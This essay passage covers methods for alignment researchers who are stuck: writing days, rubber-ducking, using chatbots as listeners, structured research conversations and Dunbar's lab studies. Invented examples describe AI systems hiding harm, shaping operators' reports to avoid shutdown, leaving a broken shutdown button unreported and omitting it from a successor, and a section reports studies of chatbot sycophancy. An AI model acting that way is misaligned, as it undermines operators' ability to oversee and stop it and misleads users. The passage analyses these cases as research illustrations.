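They had also spent a lot of time talking. The Berkeley research center CHAI (2018) reports that its researcher Daniel Filan attended that summer's program from 27 June to 14 July and discussed alignment problems there with MIRI researchers. The 2018 writing day therefore came about two weeks in, and any progress in the posts might have come from those conversations. Not all the authors were beginners, either. Filan wrote one of the better-received posts, and the two with the highest scores were by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both MIRI researchers. A fairer test would be to ask everyone in the morning what they planned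 to try next, have half of them write and half do something else, and ask everyone again in the evening.

Publishing everything at once also made the feedback worse. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the posts, normally got five or six posts a day, and the 2018 event produced about five times as many. Commenting on the 2019 announcement, one regular reader described switching between posts and having to force themselves to comment. The organizers promised to highlight three to five posts at a time over the following weeks to give each a second chance at discussion.

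### Refine and Inkhaven

Refine was an incubator for conceptual alignment researchers that adamShimi ran in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company in London. It had five participants and held regular blog post days. In *Refine's second blog post day*, he reports that participants wrote fewer posts than the first time, but that even those who didn't write one did interesting research while trying to, or read things that excited them. Of all these accounts, this comes closest to saying that attempting a draft gets research moving. However, it is the organizer's impression from the next day and gives no details about the research.

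*Refine: what helped me write more?* (2022) describes what one participant tried. They switched from full posts to "shortforms", brief notes of about a paragraph, and left drafts alone for a while instead of finishing them in one sitting. It also helped to lower their expectations, follow Wentworth's rule, and start from something they had already ranted about to somebody. They tried recording rants and transcribing them with software, but the transcripts were too messy to use. Writing with other people worked well with one collaborator but often failed when the two writers wanted different things.

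The group published about 25 posts, and everyone said they would highly recommend the program. But in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, adamShimi scores the program zero out of five on its original goal of producing researchers with their own, radically different agendas. He mostly blames how he recruited participants and structured the program, so the result isn't evidence against writing, but it does show that a group can write a lot, feel more productive, and still miss its research goal.

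Inkhaven took daily writing much further. It is a month-long residency in Berkeley for bloggers of all kinds, first held in November 2025, and its first residents included several alignment researchers. Gwern explains in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* that residents had to write more than 500 words every day or leave. Pace, who organized it, surveyed 36 residents at the end and published the results as *A statistical analysis of Inkhaven*. Forty-one people finished 30 posts in 30 days, and the average rating for that format was 6.4 out of 10. Residents reported relatively strong growth in most of the skills he asked about, but not in generating or articulating ideas, the two skills that matter most to someone who is stuck. When Pace asked one resident about idea generation, they said they had arrived with plenty of ideas and had come to write.

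The best account of writing as a way to think is aelerinya's *Inkhaven, 25 days in, 5 days remaining*. She already knew that writing about a problem helped her resolve it. At Inkhaven she found that most of the benefit came from reorganizing her rambling notes so that someone else could understand them, because that was when she saw what the problem was. Her problems were mostly personal, such as whether to stay in Paris and whether to keep working on French AI policy, so her experience only suggests that this might help with alignment. She also admits that she kept putting off the posts she cared about most and wrote easy ones instead.

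Other residents had similar trouble with the deadline. One told Pace that they had published "garbage filler" on more than a couple of evenings. Another left most of their "prickly" posts unpublished because they couldn't be careful enough in a day. In *Mid-Inkhaven Review*, Nottingham describes wanting to spend time on code and fine-tuning experiments but finding it very difficult with 500 words due every day. A daily quota could make things worse for a researcher who is stuck because they lack a measurement.

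In *I finished Inkhaven*, Lermen recommends the residency for improving research. But he often struggled to find an idea, started late, and submitted just before bed, so nobody could review the draft, even though he had an assigned editor. He suggests staggering the posts so that a reviewer has a day with each one while the author drafts the next.

The residency is also weak evidence about alignment because much of the writing was about other things. *Subscribe to my Inkhaven feed* is by a writer who had mostly covered AI, agent foundations and mathematics on LessWrong but expected to write mainly about other subjects that month. The first group was heavily focused on AI, but the second, in April 2026, was broader, and henryaj's *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven* describes poets, novelists and playwrights in it. *Going Back* (2026), by the returning alumnus Signore Galilei, reports that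 the new residents posted closer to the deadline and wrote too many posts about Inkhaven itself.

Astral Codex Ten's *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* (2026) describes a student who wrote an essay about losing their faith in humanity and then recovering it. The second half never sounded right because the student had mostly not recovered that faith yet. A researcher who has rewritten the same paragraph four times could likewise ask whether they believe it.

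### Choosing where to write

A writer can keep a draft in a notebook, send it to a few colleagues or publish it. Nobody seems to have measured how these options compare for alignment research, so the table gives rough judgments based on the accounts above.

| Format | Speed | Candor | Quality of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Minutes | Highest, since nobody else will read them | Only what the writer notices on rereading |
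| Shared document | Hours, plus the wait for comments | High, if the writer trusts the readers | Often the best, because the readers know the problem and can ask follow-up questions |
| Short forum note | Hours to a day | Fairly high, if the author labels it as rough | Unpredictable, from no replies to an objection that no colleague would have raised |
| Full post | Days to weeks | Lower, since authors may drop whatever they can't defend | Can be thorough, but comes after the author has committed to an argument |

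Private notes suit MIRI's first pass, where half the lines may be nonsense. But a writer can leave phrases in them that no one else would understand, which is probably why aelerinya got more from rewriting hers for a reader. Sharing a document also requires writing for a reader, without making an embarrassing mistake public. Karnofsky shows his drafts to friends first for roughly this purpose, though he waits until he can no longer easily find flaws in them himself. A stuck researcher should probably ask sooner, since they may need someone else to find the flaw.

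Short notes also have a better chance of getting finished. Gwern regularly talks to people about their AI projects and finds that what they just told him would be valuable to others as a blog post, but they never write it. He thinks of a project as a series of stages, any of which can end it. If someone has a 50% chance of completing each stage, a project with six stages gets finished about once in 64 attempts, and one with three stages about once in eight. Leaving out the literature search, the polished introduction and the full set of examples could therefore make a post eight times as likely to get finished. His rule is to write something up once he has explained it three times, because by then he has several rough drafts.

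A full post is worth writing once the argument has survived some criticism and other people need to build on it. Before that, it mostly adds weeks of work on presentation, which upvotes can make feel like research. In the debate example, the researcher got the most useful question from one colleague who had read three sentences. They should probably show that colleague the ten-step argument next, and post a short note on the forum if neither of them can see how to find the error.

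## Explaining to an imagined reader, a rubber duck or a chatbot

A colleague isn't always free, and a researcher may not want to take up someone's time with an idea that fails as soon as they start explaining it. They can first explain it to an object, an imagined reader or a chatbot, which can also reply.

### A listener who says nothing

Rubber-ducking comes from *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), in which Andrew Hunt and David Thomas advise programmers to explain their code step by step to someone else when they can't find a bug. The listener doesn't need to say anything. The original duck belonged to Greg Pugh, a research assistant who carried it around for this purpose.

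*Thank you for holding my duck* tells a similar story about a researcher who, when stuck, takes his rubber duck to a colleague and asks them to hold it. He explains his problem, often sees the answer halfway through, thanks the colleague for holding the duck, and leaves. The story may never have happened, since the writer only vaguely remembers it as coming from Bell Labs or Xerox PARC, two corporate research centers.

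Suppose a researcher wants to catch AI systems lying by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They explain the plan to a rubber duck from the beginning, as if to someone who has never heard of probes. They will collect statements they know to be true or false, train the probe to tell them apart, and run it while the model answers questions. If the probe classifies an answer as false, they say, the model is lying. When they say this aloud, they notice for the first time that they have assumed every false answer is a lie, when the model may simply be mistaken. The probe would detect falsehood, but they need it to detect what the model believes.

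In the University of Sydney's *Stuck on a problem?* (2025), the computer science lecturer Elliot Varoy points out that human listeners can overlook a mistake because they bring their own assumptions about what you have already tried. A colleague who works on probes, for example, might hear the word "lying", silently supply the right meaning and miss the mistake.

Parreira, Gillet and Leite (2023), in *Robot Duck Debugging*, tested whether a rubber duck would work better if it responded. They had 90 people think aloud while doing a logic quiz and a puzzle about surviving on the Moon. Thirty talked to a giant rubber duck, and the other sixty, in two groups, talked to a robot that nodded and made noises such as "hmm". The duck group answered 8.4 quiz questions on average, and the robot groups answered 8.9 and 8.6. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers, in how much they talked,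 or in how demanding they found the tasks.

The duck's nodding apparently adds little. But everyone had something to talk to, so the experiment can't show whether talking to the duck helped. Participants were also thinking aloud during a quiz, which is less structured than explaining a problem from the beginning.

### Rereading as a stranger

The listener can also be imaginary. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2022) rereads his drafts while pretending to be a neutral reader who knows nothing of his thoughts except what he wrote. He asks whether the text seems correct and complete to this stranger, and says "the news is usually bad". If the draft lacks a fact or qualification the stranger needs, Graham adds it and rereads. A stranger reading "The probe detects when the model is lying" would want to know how the probe distinguishes a lie from a mistake.

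Graham considers writing a stricter test than talking, because the writer has to settle on a single sequence of words and can't rely on tone of voice. A writer can also go over the same ideas far more often than a conversation would allow. Graham sometimes spends two weeks on an essay and rereads drafts fifty times.

Graham concludes that nobody who hasn't written about a topic has fully formed ideas about it. This seems too strong. His premise is that writing always improves an idea, even for an expert. But then a second essay would improve it again, and nobody's ideas would ever be fully formed. He also accepts that people can play chess and do some mathematics in their heads. A stuck researcher only needs the weaker claim that a draft usually exposes gaps its author hadn't noticed. Graham adds that putting an idea into words doesn't guarantee that it's right.

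"Socratic ducking" replaces the duck with a person who can ask clarifying questions, but no more than about one every five minutes. The partner saves any advice for the end, because the exercise is meant to give the speaker practice solving their own problems. If the speaker says that something makes them feel "like a spiky sheep", the partner should nod, as long as the phrase seems to mean something to the speaker. That is reasonable for a personal problem, but in alignment research a phrase like "the model really knows" can mean a lot to the speaker and still hide the confusion, so a partner should probably interrupt at every private phrase.

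One person can also be both explainer and listener by imagining where a friend would get lost. The people who propose this call it "highly experimental". It depends on noticing where your explanation stops making sense, which is hard if you've missed the gap so far. They suggest recording yourself talking as if to a friend, because this pushes you to explain in more detail.

### One claim, three readers

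Graham's stranger is rational but otherwise blank. Giving the reader a background changes which gaps show up. In this invented example, a researcher wants to defend the following claim:

> An AI system that lets people switch it off is safe, because they can stop it if it starts doing harm.

To explain a claim to an imagined newcomer, the researcher needs an ordinary situation, such as an AI system that pays a company's bills while an employee supervises it with an off switch. The researcher says that if the system starts sending money to the wrong accounts, the employee will switch it off. The newcomer asks how the employee would find out. If the system makes 200 payments a minute and the employee reads a report after eight hours, up to 96,000 payments could have gone wrong by then. The researcher had assumed that people notice harm while there is still time to stop it.

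A machine-learning engineer wants to know how the system learned to accept the off switch. Suppose that in training it earns one point per finished task, and the session ends when someone switches it off. If that happens after four of ten tasks, the system earns four points instead of ten. Training therefore favors anything that makes people use the switch less often, which could mean doing less harm or hiding it better. The researcher could give the system the six missing points, but would have to estimate that number, and an overestimate would reward the system for getting itself switched off. The claim assumed that training a system to perform well doesn't also teach it to avoid the switch.

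A hostile expert looks for a system that fits the description and still does harm. One such system never interferes with the off switch, but it writes the employee's daily reports, which never give the employee a reason to use the switch. The claim depends on the assumption that the system has no influence over whether people want to switch it off.

Stating these assumptions makes the claim much weaker, but it gives the researcher something to work on. They could ask what people can learn about a system without relying on its own reports. Imagining the newcomer first probably makes sense, because the expert needs a specific explanation to criticize. Someone who writes only for hostile experts may also weaken their claims until they aren't worth defending.

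However, all three readers know only what the researcher knows, so they won't question an assumption that the researcher can't imagine doubting. The imagined engineer asked about points because the researcher already understood how reward works. A researcher who didn't would have imagined an engineer with a worse question, or none. A physicist in 1880 could have written for an extremely hostile imagined critic who still never asked whether two distant events might be simultaneous for one observer and not for another.

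Reading a real opponent's objections beforehand helps somewhat. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may help more, because it can raise facts and objections the writer has never come across.

### A duck that answers

Appleton's *Large Language Models as Epistemic Rubber Ducks* suggests using a model to ask questions and offer ideas that the user is free to ignore, without treating it as an independent source of truth. There is some evidence for preferring questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI system framed its feedback as questions than when it explained directly.

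Unlike a rubber duck, a chatbot can finish your sentence. Suppose a researcher types "The model might behave differently when nobody is watching, because" and stops. The chatbot suggests "it has learned to recognize the signs of a test". This is fluent and may even be true. But the researcher stopped because they didn't know what came next, and they were writing the sentence to find out. After reading the chatbot's ending, they may never notice the gap in their own understanding.

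### How agreement misleads

Language models also tend to agree with their users at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how this affects people trying to discover something. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked for the rule behind them, which was just that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants told a GPT-5.1 chatbot their current guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another three numbers, which it chose differently for each group.

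| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. An ordinary chatbot did no better than this flattering one, and its problem seems to be which examples it offers.

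This can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks "any even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two" are equally likely, and that only one in a hundred random sets of even numbers goes up by two. They guess "going up by two", and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If the chatbot had picked this set at random from those that fit the true rule, the user would be right to raise their confidence in the guess from 50% to 99%. But it picked the set to match the guess and would have offered it under either rule, so the set is no evidence for the guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that when rational users mistake such examples for independent evidence, their beliefs don't move toward the truth on average, though each user grows more confident in their guess.

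The experiment is limited because its task took most people about five minutes and had a known answer, and because the comparison with random examples was exploratory. Also, about 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Still, the results should worry a researcher who plans to fix sycophancy by asking a chatbot to disagree, since participants with a contradicting chatbot found the rule only about half as often as those who saw random examples. The random group also lost 57 points of confidence, so a discouraging session may still be helpful.

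Sycophancy rates depend on what you count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three separate benchmarks to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoes the user's opinion, and how often it goes too far to protect the user's self-image. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which models changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed. The study's overall sycophancy rate of 58.2% also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. In another 2025 study, when users merely stated a wrong belief, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Companies have released newer models since, so these rates may be out of date. Nobody has the correct answer to an open problem yet, so echoing the user's opinion is probably a more relevant failure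 there than abandoning a correct answer.

By 2025, enough people had come to believe in false discoveries made with a chatbot that eggsyntax wrote a guide for them on LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). Common signs of a false discovery include a conversation of more than eight turns, newly invented terminology, and a chatbot that treats the user's doubts as proof that the idea is valid. One person working on such a theory half-convinced themselves that the guide didn't apply, since the AI had only helped organize their reasoning. It can be hard for users to notice when a chatbot has begun to shape the ideas they are explaining to it.

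### When the chatbot does the writing

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of helping 401 people write about gratitude. One version of their assistant asked an open-ended question after 20 seconds without typing. The other suggested the next words after about one second. People rated the suggestions as more usable but sometimes felt interrupted by them, and those who accepted more suggestions felt less in control. The questions left people with a stronger sense that the text was their own, although some people overlooked them.

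Everyone had AI help of some kind, and the two versions differed in timing as well as content, so the study can't isolate the effect of asking questions. It also measured well-being and how people felt about their writing, which are very different from finding a flaw in an argument. But the timing matters for someone who is stuck, because you can discover in twenty seconds, but probably not in one, that you don't know how your sentence ends.

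Another experiment did measure understanding. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 participants one of four AI assistants for learning an academic concept and solving a logic puzzle. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Those whose assistant gave guided hints learned the most, without a proportional rise in frustration. Only about 21 people used each assistant. The experimenters also knew the right answers, and nobody could write such hints for an open problem. A chatbot could easily still give researchers a false sense of understanding on such a problem.

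In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI help reduced the perceived effort of writing by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale and lowered writers' sense of ownership by a similar amount. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people who used their own reading highlights to personalize the AI's help accepted more of its output, edited less and wrote shorter drafts than a comparison group. This may be acceptable for a routine report, but a stuck researcher needs some of that effort, because struggling with a sentence is often how they find out what is wrong with the idea.

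The model's opinions can also influence the writer's. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted both the views people expressed in the text and the opinions they reported afterwards. A researcher could pick up a hidden assumption this way and later defend it as their own.

LessWrong changed its rules in 2026 partly because AI editing can change the meaning of a text. Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a labeled block. They can still use models to find facts, arguments and examples, provided they write the text themselves. The moderators argue that readers should be able to ask an author why they are so confident in a claim. If a model rephrased the claim, the author may reread it and find that they are less confident than it suggests. Some users may struggle to separate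 their own contribution from the model's. In a discussion of the forum's earlier policy, one commenter estimated that Claude was "around 40-50% of my thinking process".

Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, objected to the new rule. He dictates a rough draft, has a model clean it up in his own style, and edits the result. The moderators replied that this was fine if the model's editing was light. One of them added that people, including experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind text that a model helped to write. Dictating first seems a sensible compromise for a stuck researcher, because they have to explain the whole idea before the model changes anything.

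### Keeping a chatbot in the listener's role

Nobody seems to have tested any of the following methods on an open research problem, though experimenters have tried some of them on students and online volunteers.

The simplest precaution is to write or dictate the whole explanation before opening the chat, including the place where it breaks down. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote more detailed prompts for a story reported thinking more deeply about the story. The benefit leveled off as the prompt approached the length of the story. This evidence is self-reported and concerns fiction, so it supports the precaution only weakly.

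The researcher can then restrict what the chatbot does, with an instruction such as:

> Ask me one question at a time about whatever is unclear or doesn't follow. Don't answer your own questions, suggest ideas or write any text for me.

Favero and colleagues tested something similar with 65 secondary-school students. Their chatbot, MAIKE, questions students about their essays and is instructed never to supply arguments or wording. A comparison group used a more general chatbot built on the same model. About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. MAIKE's users spent more of their conversation on ideas (56% against 44%), and students who carried an idea from the conversation into a revision tended to improve more. Favero and colleagues call the study exploratory, and better students may be more likely to make such revisions.

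In *Critical Inker*, Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) also built a chatbot that questions writers about logical errors, but they have tested it with users only in a small pilot. The system judged logical validity correctly 87% of the time, so a researcher should expect some of a chatbot's objections to be wrong.

Asking a chatbot for examples without revealing your guess should also help. For the off-switch claim, the researcher could ask for ten varied situations in which people supervise an automated system, then check the claim against each one themselves. Batista and Griffiths ran the closest test of this, but their random examples came from a prepared list. A chatbot asked for varied examples may produce a much narrower range.

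eggsyntax recommends getting a verdict on the finished argument from a model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation, with memory and personalization turned off. eggsyntax also advises users not to present the work as their own, to decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and not to take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss it. This advice is sensible, but eggsyntax reports no test of it.

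Finally, the researcher can close the chat and rewrite the argument from memory. If they can't, they probably haven't understood it yet. This also gives them a quick check on where the argument came from, though nobody appears to have tested the method either. Simon Willison (2026), who writes about language models, has a similar rule for his blog. He writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I" himself, and has models proofread it.

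## Explaining to a colleague who asks questions

A colleague knows things the researcher doesn't and gets confused in different places, so their questions can expose assumptions that the researcher would miss when explaining to an imagined reader. A colleague can also do harm, usually by replacing a half-formed idea with one of their own. MIRI's field guide and an essay by John Wentworth both try to prevent this by giving the two people different jobs.

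### Transmitter and receiver

MIRI finds that research conversations go better when mostly two people are talking in any five-minute stretch. One person, the transmitter, tries to convey something, such as a confusion, a chain of reasoning or a piece of background, and the other, the receiver, tries to understand it. The transmitter explains at the level that suits the receiver, because an explanation pitched at four or five people usually works less well for all of them.

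The conversation might go like this:

1. The transmitter says what they have, including claims they know are partly wrong.
2. The receiver repeats it in different words, or writes it on a board, and the transmitter corrects whatever came out wrong.
3. The receiver thinks of at least two things the transmitter could mean and asks a question that separates them.
4. The receiver draws out implications by asking "Would that mean X?"
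5. Whenever something doesn't make sense, the receiver says so and keeps asking.
6. Once there is a firm proposal that seems to make sense, the receiver looks for ways to make it fail.

MIRI offers these as moves to choose from, and only the last has a fixed place. The third guards against the habit of mistaking an unfamiliar idea for a familiar one. A receiver with only one interpretation in mind can usually make every answer fit it. Drawing out implications tests whether the receiver has understood, and an absurd implication suggests that the two of them went wrong earlier. It also encourages the transmitter, who can see somebody using the idea.

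The transmitter may make claims that are "totally fake", as long as they keep sight of the intuition behind them. MIRI suggests announcing every so often that everything you are about to say is wrong. The receiver assumes there is something interesting behind the claim and helps to find it, even if the claim as stated has a fatal flaw. The transmitter can also decline a question because they don't want to think about it right now. This protects a fragile train of thought, but it also lets them avoid the question that would expose the problem, so the receiver should probably write it down and ask again later.

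When a stuck researcher has nothing to explain, the colleague can playfully ask about things that seem too basic to question, or defend an absurd position until somebody objects.

### Copying the speaker's picture

Wentworth's *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations* describes the receiver's job as being an upgraded rubber duck. The receiver tries to build an accurate copy of the picture in the other person's head. The receiver can't copy a part that isn't there yet, so asking about it pushes the other person to fill it in. The running example is a session in which someone tries to turn a fuzzy intuition into a mathematical conjecture.

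He suggests asking for an example, then for two or three examples that are as different as possible, and for an "anti-example", a case where the idea would not apply. As an invented illustration, suppose someone says that intelligent agents keep their options open. They might first mention a chess player who avoids committing to an attack. Asked for a very different example, they mention a company that holds a lot of cash, which shows that the idea doesn't depend on having an opponent. Asked for an anti-example, they think of a smoker who throws away their cigarettes. The smoker gives up an option on purpose because they don't trust what they will do later. This shows that the speaker had been assuming an agent that trusts its own future choices.

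A receiver who recognizes an idea may want to say, "Ah, this is just like Person's Theorem!" ("Person's Theorem" is Wentworth's stand-in for any known result.) The two people then discuss the theorem, which is much easier because somebody has already worked it out. But the transmitter had reasons for expecting their own idea to be useful, often reasons they couldn't yet put into words, and these may not apply to the theorem. For example, if a receiver hears "options" and brings up the pricing of financial options, the conversation could be excellent without anyone ever thinking of the smoker. Wentworth advises the receiver to note the theorem and raise it later.

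He does allow suggestions when the receiver offers them as comparisons and asks where they fail to match. If the transmitter has a firm grip on the idea, explaining exactly why a suggestion is wrong can help them make progress. If their grip is weak, even a casual suggestion like "I'm imagining this as a set of vectors" may be hard to get rid of.

Wentworth also forbids trying to solve the problem during the conversation. To work on a solution, people have to settle on a statement of the problem, and they will probably settle on whatever version they have at that moment. The receiver can still ask whether this sounds like the sort of problem a certain technique would solve, because the answer can help clarify the problem. MIRI lets the receiver attack a proposal once it is clear, but the difference is fairly small, because Wentworth would say that by then the two people have moved on to another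 conversation.

### An invented conversation about a shutdown button

The following conversation is invented. The person explaining has been trying to say what makes an AI agent safe, and so far has one sentence: "A safe agent does not resist shutdown." They are picturing an agent that controls the robots in a warehouse and can be turned off with a button on the wall.

The receiver repeats this as "When somebody presses the button, the agent stops, and it does nothing beforehand to prevent them from pressing it." The transmitter agrees. They could end the conversation here, each believing they had understood the other. But the receiver looks for a second interpretation and realizes that the sentence could describe either of two quite different agents.

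"One agent might be indifferent to the button because it gets the same score whether or not anybody presses it," the receiver says. "Another might want whatever the operators want, and stop because they want it to. Do you mean either of those?" The transmitter had never distinguished the two and doesn't see why the difference matters, since both agents stop.

The receiver needs a case in which the two agents behave differently, for example: "One night the agent notices that the wire behind the button has come loose, and nobody else knows. Does it repair the wire?"

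They work this out with made-up numbers. The agent gets one point per crate and moves 60 crates an hour. To make it indifferent to being switched off, its designers give it credit, whenever someone switches it off, for all the crates it would otherwise have moved. If it spends ten minutes repairing the wire, it loses ten points. It gains nothing from a working button, because with the credit it scores the same whether it is switched off or carries on. The indifferent agent therefore leaves the wire loose and has no reason to tell anyone. The agent that wants what the operators want repairs the wire or reports it, because the operators would want the button to work.

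"It has to repair it," says the transmitter. "So I meant the second one." The receiver tests an implication by describing an operator who misreads a gauge and reaches for the button. The agent knows about the mistake, and knows that the operator will be furious to lose a night's work. If the agent wants what the operator really wants, does it block the button? The transmitter says that the agent must not block it. The agent can point out the mistake, but the operator decides.

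| Situation | Indifferent agent | Agent that wants what the operators want | What the transmitter wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator presses the button | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The wire comes loose | Ignores it | Repairs or reports it | Repairs or reports it |
| An operator reaches for the button by mistake | Does nothing | May block the button | May warn the operator, but never blocks the button |

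Neither agent does what the transmitter wants in every row. The transmitter had assumed that the button works, so the sentence covered how the agent responds to a press but not whether a press would reach it. They had also assumed that obeying the button was the same as serving the operators' wishes.

The receiver then asks for an example as different from the warehouse as possible, and the transmitter thinks of an agent that writes the software for its own replacement. This agent has no loose wire to repair, but it could leave the button out of the replacement. If adding the button takes ten minutes and earns no points, the indifferent agent won't add it.

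The person explaining now has a narrower question. What goal would make an agent keep the button working, both in itself and in anything it builds, while leaving the decision to press it entirely to people? They don't know the answer, but they can write down a scoring rule and check it against four cases, which they couldn't do with the original sentence.

### How these conversations go wrong

The receiver could have answered the first sentence with the hostile expert's objection to the off switch, that an agent can accept shutdown and still hide harm. The transmitter would then have started defending or patching a sentence that neither of them understood yet. MIRI asks receivers not to criticize an idea until the transmitter has properly expressed it, because early criticism makes it harder for the transmitter to think and speak freely.

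Even the helpful receiver in the example did some damage. The receiver described two agents and explicitly allowed for the possibility that neither was right. Neither was, but the transmitter still chose the second. Wentworth warns that people may feel vaguely uneasy about a framing without realizing that the framing is the problem. He wants them to have room to explain the idea from their own starting point. The receiver might have done better to ask about the loose wire before describing the two agents.

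Two people can also leave a conversation satisfied but with different ideas of what was said. MIRI calls this the double illusion of transparency and has any third person in the room watch for it, while speaking perhaps less than 10% of the words. Without a third person, the two could each write down what the agent does about the loose wire and then compare answers. They would see a disagreement immediately, whereas people usually say yes when asked "Does that make sense?"

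This patience is wasted on a transmitter who wants help with a solution. Suppose they had already worked out the four cases and were looking for a scoring rule that handles them. They would be missing a technique, and an hour of requests for examples would infuriate them. A receiver who knew a relevant theorem should just tell them. One reader of Wentworth's essay objects that he leaves out the first step, agreeing on what kind of conversation this is. Without that step, someone who hoped for new ideas may be disappointed to hear their own repeated back. The reader thinks the name "rubber ducking" is so useful because it tells both people what to expect, and the listener doesn't have to worry about having nothing to add.

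Another reader finds it hard to hold back. They enjoy building on other people's ideas, and when they don't, they feel slow and sidelined and start asking questions that barely touch the problem. This is serious because the method depends on good questions. Agreeing to swap roles after half an hour might help. Some excellent researchers may also be poor receivers who should do something else.

Neither guide comes with a test, and a transmitter who enjoyed having an attentive listener may overestimate how much they learned.

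### What Dunbar recorded in four laboratories

Most psychological research on scientific reasoning, as Schunn and Anderson point out, has studied neither real scientists nor real scientific tasks. But for *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. After getting to know them, he decided to concentrate on their weekly meetings. The scientists often couldn't remember later how an idea had developed, and the meetings showed this more fully than their notebooks or papers did.

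Dunbar followed 19 research projects. Before a meeting he asked the presenter what their hypotheses were, what they thought the data meant and what they planned to do next. He recorded the meeting, then interviewed the presenter again to see what had changed. Independent coders classified the recorded statements.

In one talk, a postdoctoral researcher studying HIV presented five sets of findings and drew 11 general conclusions about how the virus works. Colleagues changed seven of them, narrowing three, broadening one, replacing two and throwing one out. Dunbar found people challenging conclusions in this way in all four laboratories. In the HIV group, 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person.

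He also recorded a discovery as it happened, though he disguised the diseases to keep the laboratory anonymous. A postdoctoral researcher had studied two types of immune cell. Everyone expected one type to go to the heart and the other to the joints, each causing disease where it arrived. The postdoc found both types in both places. The director asked how that had happened, and the postdoc said he didn't know. The director then asked more specifically what the two types had in common that let them into the heart.

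He could start to answer this because it reminded him of a colleague's experiments. Others built on his answer until the group noticed they had all assumed that a single mechanism both brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there. They replaced it with two separate mechanisms, and everyone in the room shouted with excitement.

Like the question about the loose wire, the director's second question replaced one the speaker couldn't answer with one they could. But the surprising result had come first. The blog post *How real science labs work* (2014) quotes another chapter in which Dunbar gives three conditions for this kind of conceptual change: the finding is surprising, the researcher believes it isn't an error, and other members of the group challenge the researcher's interpretation.

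Dunbar asked the same researcher how he had made the discovery, first a week afterward and then after one, three and nine months. The researcher never mentioned that the group had reasoned it out together. This is a good reason to be careful with alignment researchers' accounts of how they got unstuck. Someone who remembers solving a problem at their desk may have forgotten the question a colleague asked the day before.

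### From biology to theory

The biologists' conversations depended heavily on data. In four meetings of the immunology laboratory, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted 176 exchanges about 18 unexpected findings, or about ten each, and only 23 about 22 expected ones, or about one each. A theorist has fewer surprises to bring. The closest equivalent is probably a case where their idea gives an answer they don't want, and a receiver can help to find one. However, the immune cells really were in the joints, whereas the transmitter only judged that a safe agent ought to repair the wire. A group can talk itself into or out of a judgment much more easily than a finding.

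*Distributed Reasoning* (Dama and Dunbar, 1996) looked at when people in six recorded meetings added to one another's reasoning. It made little difference whether they were discussing theory, methods, findings or conclusions. "Theory" here meant background information and current understanding of the biology, not working out what a concept means, so the result may not apply to conceptual work. People reasoned together most when they discussed studies they hadn't started yet. Such discussions may be what a stuck researcher needs, though six meetings are too few to establish this.

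The results also varied with the presenter's status. Ordinary members' contributions accounted for about 50% of the variation in shared reasoning when a technician presented and 21% when a graduate student did. The laboratory head's contributions accounted for 16% when a technician presented and 31% when a graduate student did. With only three meetings of each kind, these differences could easily come from the particular people involved.

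The recordings also include no comparison with scientists working alone. Dunbar acknowledges that in many experiments, groups asked to come up with new ideas did no better than individuals. He replies that these groups were strangers working on arbitrary problems, and predicts that groups with shared goals and varied knowledge would beat individuals on real ones. His prediction is plausible, but he didn't test it. He also chose laboratories with outstanding records, so their habits may not be the reason they did well. He expects his findings to generalize because he saw similar reasoning in other biology laboratories and among doctors discussing patients. But doctors have test results and see whether the patient recovers, so their work is not much closer to conceptual research than biology is.

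The biologists didn't show Wentworth's restraint, either. They proposed hypotheses freely and made 99 analogies in 16 meetings, 97 of them to something else in biology. Perhaps this did no harm because presenters arrived with results and definite conclusions. MIRI also allows open criticism at that stage. Dunbar's recordings are therefore better evidence for challenging a clear proposal than for drawing out a vague one.

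Dunbar's research may also help in choosing whom to ask. He recommends that members of a group have different but overlapping backgrounds. *How real science labs work* quotes passages in which groups whose members all knew the same things responded to trouble by changing the temperature or the chemical concentrations until something worked. The Wilson Quarterly (2010), summarizing a magazine article about Dunbar's research, adds that mixed groups solved problems better partly because members had to explain their experiments in more abstract terms. This account is third-hand, and it describes researchers from "unrelated fields", whereas Dunbar recommends some overlap. For most alignment problems, a good choice is probably someone who can follow the argument but works on something else.

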